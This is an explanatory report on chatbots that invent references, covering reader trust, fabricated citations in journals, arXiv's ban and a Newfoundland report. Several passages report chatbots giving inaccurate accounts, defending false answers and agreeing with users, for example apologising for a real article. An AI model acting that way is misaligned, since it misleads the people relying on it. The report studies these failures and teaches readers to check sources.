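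A reader can't check a chatbot's claim against an invented article, because the article has no text. A reader who looks for it finds nothing and may conclude, as Steven Schwartz did, that it exists but is hard to find.

None of these experiments asked students to pick out invented references from a list, so they don't show how well students would do. The difficulty probably varies by chatbot. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot repeated itself so much that its invented references were fairly easy to spot, while other chatbots mixed subtler inventions with real references. It also notes that students, and even academics, frequently don't check whether references are real.

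People's accounts of their own habits are unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey of researchers in which 87 per cent claimed to always verify citations from AI, while 42 per cent copied formatted references without checking them. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29 per cent gave both answers.

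### How sure the model is, and how sure readers are

A model's probabilities contain some information about whether an answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

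In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

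Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old. Most participants knew little about the subjects, much like a student looking for sources on an unfamiliar topic.

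### What makes an invention convincing

There is much better evidence that confident wording makes readers believe an answer than that fluent writing does, although fluency is the most familiar explanation. None of these experiments compared a fluent answer with a clumsy one of the same content. In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people believed answers introduced with "I am sure" more than those introduced with "I am somewhat sure", and believed those introduced with "I am not sure" least. Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people treated an answer that echoed their own wording as more faithful to its source. Invented titles often echo the user's request.

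Longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgement, which suggests that precise detail is persuasive too. A volume number and page range could plausibly have the same effect, but these experiments did not test that.

The bracketed numbers are direct evidence that a citation's format affects trust, because they raised trust even though people seldom checked where they led. A complete reference looks even more like the product of research, but none of these studies compared well-formed references with badly formed ones.

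A record of right answers should make people less watchful. Ding and colleagues compare this to the way a mechanic earns a little more trust with each successful repair. The evidence is thin, however. Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI trusted its answers more, but people who trust a product also tend to use it more. In the smaller experiment, participants checked citations about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning, though months of use could still have an effect. Chatbots with search now invent so few citations that a student can check dozens, find nothing wrong, and have little reason to keep checking.

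A chatbot's wrong answer can mislead people even when they aren't rushed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They scored 25 percentage points higher than people without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The second experiment added time pressure, which changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice misled them with or without it.

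This is also the best evidence here for a general habit of deferring to automated advice. Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles, and consulting it raised their confidence even when its answer was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and less common among those who enjoy thinking problems through.

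Training in AI doesn't stop people from trusting a chatbot's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six made-up cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

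But people do not always defer to AI. Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same information less when they believed that AI had produced it. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students each made a diagnosis and then saw a contrary opinion presented as ChatGPT's. The students changed only about 16 per cent of their diagnoses.

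When people consulted the chatbot may explain much of the difference. The medical students had already committed to an answer, while people solving the puzzles could ask the chatbot before they had one. Someone who asks for a reference usually has no answer of their own to compare it with, so the puzzle experiments are probably closer to that situation.

### Asking the chatbot whether a source is real

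A reader who doubts a reference may ask the chatbot to confirm it, as Schwartz did with "Varghese". If the chatbot can't use a search engine, its reply comes from the same model with the same gaps in its information. The model is also now predicting its next words from text that includes the invented reference.

In 2023, Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane got five invented medical references from ChatGPT, then prompted it again. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, it returned the same false titles with different years and identification numbers, and the new numbers also belonged to unrelated papers.

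In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime, falsely claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

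ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before producing any of the reasoning the question required. When that first word was wrong, the most likely continuation was a justification for it. In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

Those figures are out of date. Errors fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step, which reasoning models now do by default. The questions could also be answered by reasoning, unlike most requests for a reference, where reasoning can't recover a missing page number.

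Later tests suggest that the weakness persists. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models corrected an error less often when it was in their own output than when somebody else presented it. The gap, which the researchers call a "blind spot", averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 downloadable models without special training in reasoning, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led the models to correct themselves more often, so they had some unused ability to do so.

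False claims tend to follow one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tested small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one in the smallest version, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Some of this is because models know little about certain subjects, but a weaker pattern remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. None of these were leading models, which may do considerably better.

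The wording of the question can also influence the reply. Müller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that five chatbots systematically tended to agree with their users. A student who asks "You made that up, didn't you?" may therefore get an apology even if the article is real.

Asking the question again from scratch is probably better than asking the chatbot to confirm its answer, since comparing two independent answers removed many of the errors in the SimpleQA tests. A chatbot with a search engine can also look for the article, but the reader needs to open the page it finds, because that page is the evidence.

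### Warnings and expressions of doubt

The simplest remedy is a line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues showed such a warning to half of the medical students in their study. Those students changed 15.9 per cent of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3 per cent among students who didn't see it. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people had given to advice in earlier experiments, so a warning had little trust to reduce. It might still affect more trusting readers.

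In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can make people doubt an answer more without leading them to check it, and most studies measure only whether people rely on the answer in the end.

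*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons why warnings fail. Readers may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, or they may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. Similarly, Li and Aral found that explaining how Google's AI search works, including its drawbacks, made no difference to trust on average but raised it among people who had never used generative AI.

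A warning that never changes also doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues think it is more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, and cite a study in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For references, a useful warning might say that the chatbot often gets page numbers and co-authors wrong and is least reliable on recent or obscure work. These experiments did not test such a warning.

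Expressing doubt in an answer can help readers if it matches the model's chances of being right. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which "I am not sure" accompanied low-probability answers and "I am sure" accompanied high-probability ones. In those cases, readers had confidence closer to the models' accuracy and were better at telling right answers from wrong. The researchers selected these cases from existing responses, so they did not test a chatbot that adjusts its wording as it answers.

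Colour-coding was less successful. When Li and Aral highlighted uncertain passages in orange and confident ones in green, people trusted the whole answer less than they did without highlighting.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback worked better than most warnings. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants in the third puzzle experiment who received both were far more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong, though wrong advice still lowered their scores. Outside a laboratory, feedback on an invented reference may come weeks later from a teacher or a judge, or not at all.

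### What blanket distrust costs

Several of these remedies make people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people solve logic problems from an American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of which was wrong. The researchers tried adding a warning, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that left people to work out the answer themselves.

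All three could make people rely less on bad advice, but they generally made people rely less on good advice too. Only the warning made people better at choosing when to follow the chatbot, and only on the logic problems. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

Overruling a chatbot is only useful if the reader is more likely to be right than the chatbot. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33 per cent of the time. They would have been right 39 per cent of the time on the same questions if they had accepted its answers.

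The puzzle experiments allow a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right to help people on average. If it adds 25 points when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, it must be right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Most current chatbots easily exceed that on everyday questions. But a single invented case can harm a lawyer far more than one right answer helps, so an average suits puzzles better than legal briefs.

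Rejecting every reference also wastes more real studies as chatbots improve. At the rate of invention in the July 2026 tests of chatbots with search, a student who rejected all the chatbots' references would discard more than 300 real studies for every invented one. Checking references takes little time and helps readers avoid both trusting invented studies and rejecting real ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about one minute longer on the question than those who did not.

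## Invented references in published research

Researchers also use chatbots to find literature and format reference lists, and some publish the references without looking them up. Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist, found a citation that credited him with an article that does not exist. According to *Nature* (2026), the title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

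Two large studies from May 2026 tried to count invented references in published papers. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely.

### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the larger count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives, searching for each title in two scholarly databases, and found 95.1 per cent of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest.

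A title that none of these searches finds may still belong to a real work, either because no database lists the work or because the software garbled the title. Papers also contained untraceable references before ChatGPT, at a fairly level rate from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as ordinary error and count only the excess.

Suppose that 1 per cent of an archive's references were untraceable in 2021 and 1.4 per cent in 2025. Out of 100,000 references from 2025, 1,400 would be untraceable, and this method would attribute 1,000 of them to ordinary error and count the other 400 as invented. The method estimates totals but doesn't identify which references were invented, so it can't show that a particular paper contains one.

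Counting every untraceable reference would greatly exaggerate the problem. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 464 suspect references in computing education papers by hand and could confirm only 30 as invented. Smaller mistakes are more common. Earlier reviews cited in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. A misspelt name or wrong page number seldom prevents a reader from finding the work. Zhao and colleagues check only titles, so they ignore such errors but also miss references that combine a real title with the wrong authors.

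The table shows their estimates for August 2025, the last month in their data.

| Archive | Contents | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

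The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025 by assuming that the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

Most affected papers contain only a few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which untraceable references accounted for no more than a tenth of the list rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which they accounted for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. The share of these heavily affected papers rose more on SSRN, by 2 points. Zhao and colleagues think authors typically accept a mixture of real and invented suggestions from a chatbot without checking them all.

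### What moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's volunteer moderators, helped by screening software, keep out some of these papers. By August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of invented references passed moderation. That is unsurprising, because moderators do not systematically check reference lists. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that a moderator usually "glances at the title and abstract" and that the site relies on trust.

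Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there. Rates were lowest in the most influential tenth of journals and highest in the least influential tenth, but a journal's influence made little consistent difference between those extremes.

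Journal editors have also published faulty references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references either cited articles that do not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published *Fabricated citations* in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. They searched PubMed Central for individual invented references instead of estimating an excess. The audit covered 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

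For each reference with a PubMed number, the program fetched the record for that number and compared the two. If they differed, it filtered out harmless discrepancies, such as an abbreviated title, then searched four databases for the work. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them listed the title. If the work existed and only the number was wrong, it recorded an ordinary error.

The program identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP gives the program's precision as 91 per cent, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabricated, which is far too few to explain a tenfold rise.

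As in the larger study, most affected papers had only one or two invented references. But in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and was credited to real urologists. The rate was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers. This is a particular concern in medicine, because people who write treatment guidelines rely heavily on reviews.

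### Why the two counts differ

The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 invented references in more than three years of PubMed Central papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in the same archive in August 2025 alone.

Comparing rates from about the same time narrows the gap, because the audit's total includes 2023, when invented references were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, the audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With an average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 1 in 7,700 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August is 1 in 370, about twenty times as high.

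Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the audit checked only references with PubMed numbers, which were 97.1 million of 125.6 million. PubMed issues numbers only for real records, so an invented reference has one only if a person or chatbot attached another paper's number to it. ChatGPT did this for Alkaissi and McFarlane in 2023, but many invented references have no number at all, so the audit checked the references least likely to be invented.

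By a rough calculation, the 23 per cent of references that the audit left out could account for nearly the whole difference. If almost all the invented references were in that group, about 1.2 per cent of the group would have to be invented to produce the overall rate of 0.27 per cent. This is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found a higher rate across the whole of SSRN.

The audit also required evidence against each reference. It measured how often the program was right when it flagged a reference as fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the program missed. Zhao and colleagues instead count anything that raised the untraceable rate after 2022, which could include real works that the databases had not yet listed, or real titles that a chatbot had altered too much for the software to match.

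The audit's figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true scale, but it depends on the assumption that ordinary error would have stayed level.

### Chatbots, careless copying and paper mills

The timing suggests that chatbots are responsible, although the steepest rise came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The *Lancet* paper attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and its publication. This can't be the whole explanation, because authors can post a paper on arXiv overnight and the rise there was also steepest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers began to rely more on chatbots to find references once chatbots could search the web. Search makes each reference less likely to be invented, but much heavier use could still increase the total number of invented references.

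Researchers were copying references carelessly long before chatbots. Copying from someone else's list can repeat a mistake or add one, but it usually garbles a real reference instead of creating a new title. The method used by Zhao and colleagues also subtracts the normal level of such errors, so careless copying could explain the rise only if researchers had become far more careless in 2024 for a reason unrelated to chatbots. Carelessness does explain why invented references survive, since many researchers admit to copying formatted references without checking them.

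Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are a stronger alternative. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* dates them to the 1960s and notes that their papers often had completely fabricated citations. Paper mills were also growing before ChatGPT. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* found that, by 2022, more than 10 per cent of cancer papers in the most influential tenth of journals resembled known paper-mill products. The *Lancet* audit found a suspicious group of 11 papers in one surgical journal, all with the same two core authors and with 15 invented references in total.

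The rate of untraceable references was level before 2023, however, whereas it should have been climbing if paper mills alone were responsible. The mills may have started using chatbots, in which case both explanations are partly right.

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that people rarely make up citations unaided, and its authors know of no reported case. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence, because few people searched for invented citations before 2023, and the history of paper mills suggests that some existed.

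The invented references provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that these tend to list fewer authors than real references do, as the references invented by chatbots did in Naser's audit. Any real people listed tend to be prominent researchers, whose work has 58.3 per cent more citations than that of researchers listed in comparable real references.

Invented references are also more common in papers whose abstracts show signs of AI writing, and in the branches of research where such writing is most common. The correlation across arXiv's subfields is 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A hurried author might use AI for the abstract and neglect the references for separate reasons, so these patterns do not prove by themselves that AI invented the references. In computing education, though, all 30 confirmed invented references came from the most recent papers.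 One conference had 3 in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

Chatbots are therefore very probably the main cause of the rise. But neither large study shows that a chatbot produced any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

### How a false reference spreads

Suppose a psychologist publishes a paper that cites the non-existent article by J. Carter on homework and sleep. Google Scholar lists some works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so it may create an entry for Carter's article. A student who then searches for the title finds the entry, assumes the full text is hard to get, and cites the article too. Two papers now cite it, so the next person to check has more reason to believe it exists.

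Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which match no real publication, for references from all four archives. These entries can also mislead their own method, which accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. Their count therefore leaves out invented references that have spread widely enough.

Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers were already citing some of the invented references his team found. Later chatbots may repeat them too, because developers train language models on open archives like these.

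Invented author names can spread along with invented titles. Authors named in invented references are 22.2 per cent less likely than those in real ones to match anyone with a publication record. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes "ghost" researchers with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing in the academic record.

A false claim can also spread without the invented reference that first supported it. The librarian Aaron Tay describes how a researcher may cite a respectable-looking paper whose own sources are invented. If a review then summarises both papers, the claim appears to have independent support, and anyone who checks the review's references will find that they all exist.

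Corrections could interrupt this process, but journals seldom make them. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. In one exception, which Tay mentions, Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. Authors may still use AI. 404 Media quoted Dietterich as writing that if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer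 to make changes to a summary.

Sigurðsson later described a somewhat milder procedure to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the offence, arXiv may require them to submit peer-reviewed work, but it typically lifts this condition after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it would not suspend thousands of people in a large physics collaboration for one member's submission.

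Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that the figures from Zhao and colleagues imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, the risk of punishment might be too low to deter anyone.

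Software can't yet take over that work. Badalova and Mayr tried five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, flagged 32 of those 33, but also 36 of the 71 sound ones. At that rate, for every 10,000 references on arXiv, it would flag about 38 of the 39 invented ones and some 5,000 real ones. The three test documents may have been unusually difficult, but a person would still have to review the results before arXiv banned anyone.

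Other critics find the penalty too harsh. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit (quoted by Grove, 2026, in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). He argues that errors creep in as papers pass between many co-authors, and that citing a real work for something it doesn't say is much worse. ScienceAlert adds that people in large teams trust colleagues to handle their own specialities, and that arXiv has no equivalent ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments.

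Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspect references in education journals, calls a one-year ban "lenient, if anything". David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, asks how anyone can trust authors to examine their data properly if they skip the easy task of checking their references.

Miller is right that misrepresented sources are a more serious problem, and Zhao and colleagues also consider them more common. But most invented references pass moderation and peer review, and other papers have already cited some of them, so the evidence is against his claim that they are too obviously wrong to damage the literature. The objection about co-authors is stronger, because a ban can punish someone who did not help prepare the reference list.

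### Since the ban

arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*. Submissions have kept rising. The site received more than 30,000 papers in a month for the first time in March and 40,363 in September, as Gault (2026) reports. On 1 October it limited each author to two submissions a month, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,000.

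These figures don't show whether the ban is working, since authors could be submitting more papers while checking their references more carefully. The two large studies can't settle the question either, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026. Miller predicts that invented references will disappear within a few years or even months as chatbots improve. The July 2026 tests of chatbots with search give his prediction some support, but the *Lancet* audit still found invented references increasing at the start of the year.

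Nearly 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 arXiv papers a day, and in October almost 4,000 were waiting. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was still far from using them.

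## An education report with doubtful sources, and how to check a reference

False references also turn up in government plans, which no journal reviews. On 28 August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released the final report of its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, colleges and adult learning. The report contains 110 "calls to transformation" (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, two education professors at Memorial University, led the work, which took 18 months and cost the province more than $755,000.

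Two weeks after the release, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the sources did not exist. The government later confirmed this, according to the local radio station VOCM (2025). Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) credits the discovery to Aaron Tucker, an assistant professor at Memorial who studies the history of AI in Canada and had begun going through the citations. The plan's recommendations include teaching "essential AI knowledge, including ethics, data privacy, and responsible technology use".

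Bernard Davis, then the education minister, pointed out that 15 of about 450 sources is only about 3 per cent, and said the errors did not affect the recommendations. Paul Dinn, the opposition's education critic, told VOCM that the 15 "might play a bigger part in the body of the report". James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial, read the report after CBC's story. *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*, an article in The Independent, a news site in the province, reports that he found some key statements resting on a single false reference where he had expected dozens of real ones. The number of claims left without evidence measures the damage better than the percentage of bad references.

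### Whether AI was responsible

Davis denied it. He called it "preposterous" to think that someone would ask AI for an entire education accord with 450 citations. But just asking a chatbot to fill gaps in a reference list is enough to introduce false references.

Burke and Goodnough first said in a joint statement that they had written the report themselves, with contributions from committee members and the public. On 15 September they told CBC that they did not know where the errors had arisen and could "only assume that it happened with the government" after they had submitted their text. Tucker said he could not be certain that anyone had used AI.

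The government took the report offline, and an election then brought the opposition to power. Dinn was the minister by 29 November, when the education department said the false references were "generated by AI" and unacceptable, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the department had also hired an outside firm to review every reference and promised a corrected report in the new year.

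The province has therefore acknowledged that AI was the cause. However, its statement doesn't name a program or a person, or establish whose mistake it was. The Independent took it as a hint that the government was to blame, because the department also promised stricter controls on AI "within government". But a promise about future controls is weak evidence about past errors, and the new ministers had criticised the report while in opposition. In March 2026 The Canadian Press was still more cautious, titling its article *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Comparing the reference list that the professors submitted with the one the government released would show when the false entries appeared.

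### A film from a style guide

One of the false citations was for a 2008 film from Canada's National Film Board called *Schoolyard Games*. Plagiarism Today reports that no such film exists and that the entry matches a made-up example in a University of Victoria style guide.

UVic Libraries' *APA Style Guide* (2022) shows students how to lay out references in American Psychological Association (APA) format. On page 7, under "Film or Movie", it gives the example "Schoolyard games", dated 2008, with T. Reed as producer, M. Bell as director and the National Film Board as the company. According to a note on page 1, many of the guide's examples "are fictitious and created for illustration purposes".

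Two people are very unlikely to independently invent the same title, year and film company, so the entry almost certainly came from the guide or a copy of it. A chatbot could have reproduced it from its training text or found it through a web search. The warning is six pages before the film, so a model given only the passage about films would not have received the warning.

But a person could also have pasted the example into the list as a template for formatting films and forgotten to delete it. The body of the report would help show which happened. A leftover template would probably appear only in the reference list, whereas a chatbot asked to support a claim about playgrounds might well cite the film in the text. A forgotten template also wouldn't explain the other false sources unless they came from the guide too. The match is good evidence that nobody had tried to watch the film, but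 only moderate evidence of AI.

### Checking an article or a book

Five steps are enough to check most references. The first two take a few minutes and catch most fabricated citations. The last two take longer because they require reading.

| Step | Article or book | Court case | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Put the exact title, in quotation marks, into a library catalogue, Crossref or Google Scholar | Enter the citation in a free case-law database | Fabricated citation |
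| 2. Compare | Match the author, year, journal and DOI with the record | Match the parties, court and year | Fabricated citation built from real parts |
| 3. Open | Get the work itself, not a summary | Get the full ruling | Fabricated citation that a database has picked up |
| 4. Find the passage | Search the text for the quoted words | Search the ruling for the quoted words | False quotation |
| 5. Read around it | Ask whether the work supports the claim | Ask whether the court decided that point | Misrepresented citation |

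Readers can practise checking a reference with one from another report for the same province. The province paid the consulting firm Deloitte about $1.6 million for a plan to recruit health workers. The plan cited a journal article called "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada". No journal published the article, according to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*.

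Without the quotation marks in the first step, a search for this title will bring up real articles about recruiting health workers, and a hurried reader may mistake one of them for the cited one. Crossref, the registry where many publishers record their DOIs, returns near matches even when it has no exact match, so the reader has to compare the titles word by word. A general web search may now lead to news stories about the false title, which are not evidence that the article exists. No database is complete, so if one has nothing, it is worth trying another.

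The second step is to check the cited issue's table of contents on the journal's website. In a 2024 case from Alaska, four of the six citations in a state education document named real journals, but the titles were not in the issues listed, and the links led to work on other subjects (Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI*). Someone who clicked on the links without reading the titles would have noticed nothing wrong.

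Searching only for the authors' names is a poor way to check a reference. Paoli (2025) explains in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that several of the false studies in the health plan carried the names of real researchers. A search would confirm that these people exist and perhaps that they work on the subject. It is more useful to look for the title in a researcher's own list of publications.

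The check on the health plan's article ends here, because there is no article to open. The claim it supported may still be true, but it has lost its evidence. The article supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting within the province and recruiting overseas, so the next step is to look for real research on that question and see what it found. Citing a real article with a similar title instead, without reading it, could misrepresent what that article says.

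Deloitte told The Canadian Press that it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" and that it stood by its recommendations. If the firm wrote its conclusions first and looked for references afterwards, as Steven Schwartz had, it worked in the order most likely to produce this kind of error. The province now requires companies bidding for its contracts to declare any use of AI. That wouldn't have exposed the false article, but searching for its title would have.

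The remaining steps apply when the work exists. Suppose an essay cites page 320 of a real article for the claim that homework reduces teenagers' sleep. The reader opens the article and searches for four or five distinctive words from any quotation. If the search fails, the reader should still look at the page, because a scanned document may not be searchable and a line break can split a word.

For the last step, it helps to write down the article's finding in one sentence and compare it with the sentence in the essay. An article may report that teenagers with more homework sleep less, but not show that homework is the cause. Its data may also come from only one school. Some new programs are designed to check whether a source supports a claim, but Tay, who works at a university library in Singapore, writes that no method can guarantee that a summary is faithful to its source.

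### Checking a court case

For American cases, Hicks recommends Citation Lookup, a free service on the website CourtListener. A user enters the volume, reporter and page, and the service opens the ruling found there. Entering 925 F.3d 1339, the reference ChatGPT gave for "Varghese", should lead to *J.D. v. Azar*. The parties don't match, so the citation fails at the second step.

If someone pastes in a whole paragraph, the service looks up only the first citation, so a page with one real case at the top could appear to pass. Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, also offers software developers a version that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million and flags those it can't find.

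Readers elsewhere can search for free on CanLII for Canada, and on BAILII or the National Archives' Find Case Law service for England and Wales. A missing ruling is more suspicious if it supposedly comes from a high court, since lower courts don't publish everything. When a ruling is missing, it is fair to ask whoever cited it for a copy, as Judge Castel did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Searching a ruling for the quoted words would have exposed all three false quotations in *United States v. Farris*. The fifth step takes more care with a ruling than with most articles, because judges usually set out both sides' arguments before they decide. A brief can quote a sentence accurately and still present the losing side's argument as the court's view, so the reader has to find out who won and on what grounds.

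A ruling can pass all five steps and still be useless because a later court has overturned it, as happened to *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a ruling. Hicks notes that commercial citators require a paid subscription and that Free Law Project is still building a free one. For now, someone without a subscription can search for later rulings that mention the case, or ask a law librarian.

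### Lower-risk uses for students

A chatbot is safest to use on a source the student has already opened. A student reading an article on sleep can paste in a difficult paragraph, ask what a statistical term means, and check the explanation against the article, since the chatbot may still get it wrong.

It is also fairly safe to ask for search terms. A chatbot may suggest "adolescents" and "sleep duration" to someone who has been searching for "teenagers" and "tired", and a bad suggestion wastes only one search. Asking for help with narrowing a topic or finding weak points in a draft is fairly safe too. Guidelines from the University of Kentucky (2025) use the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe how these programs perform some tasks well and others less well. Without a search, asking for a page number is much riskier than asking for an explanation of a paragraph, though the two tasks may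 look similar to a student.

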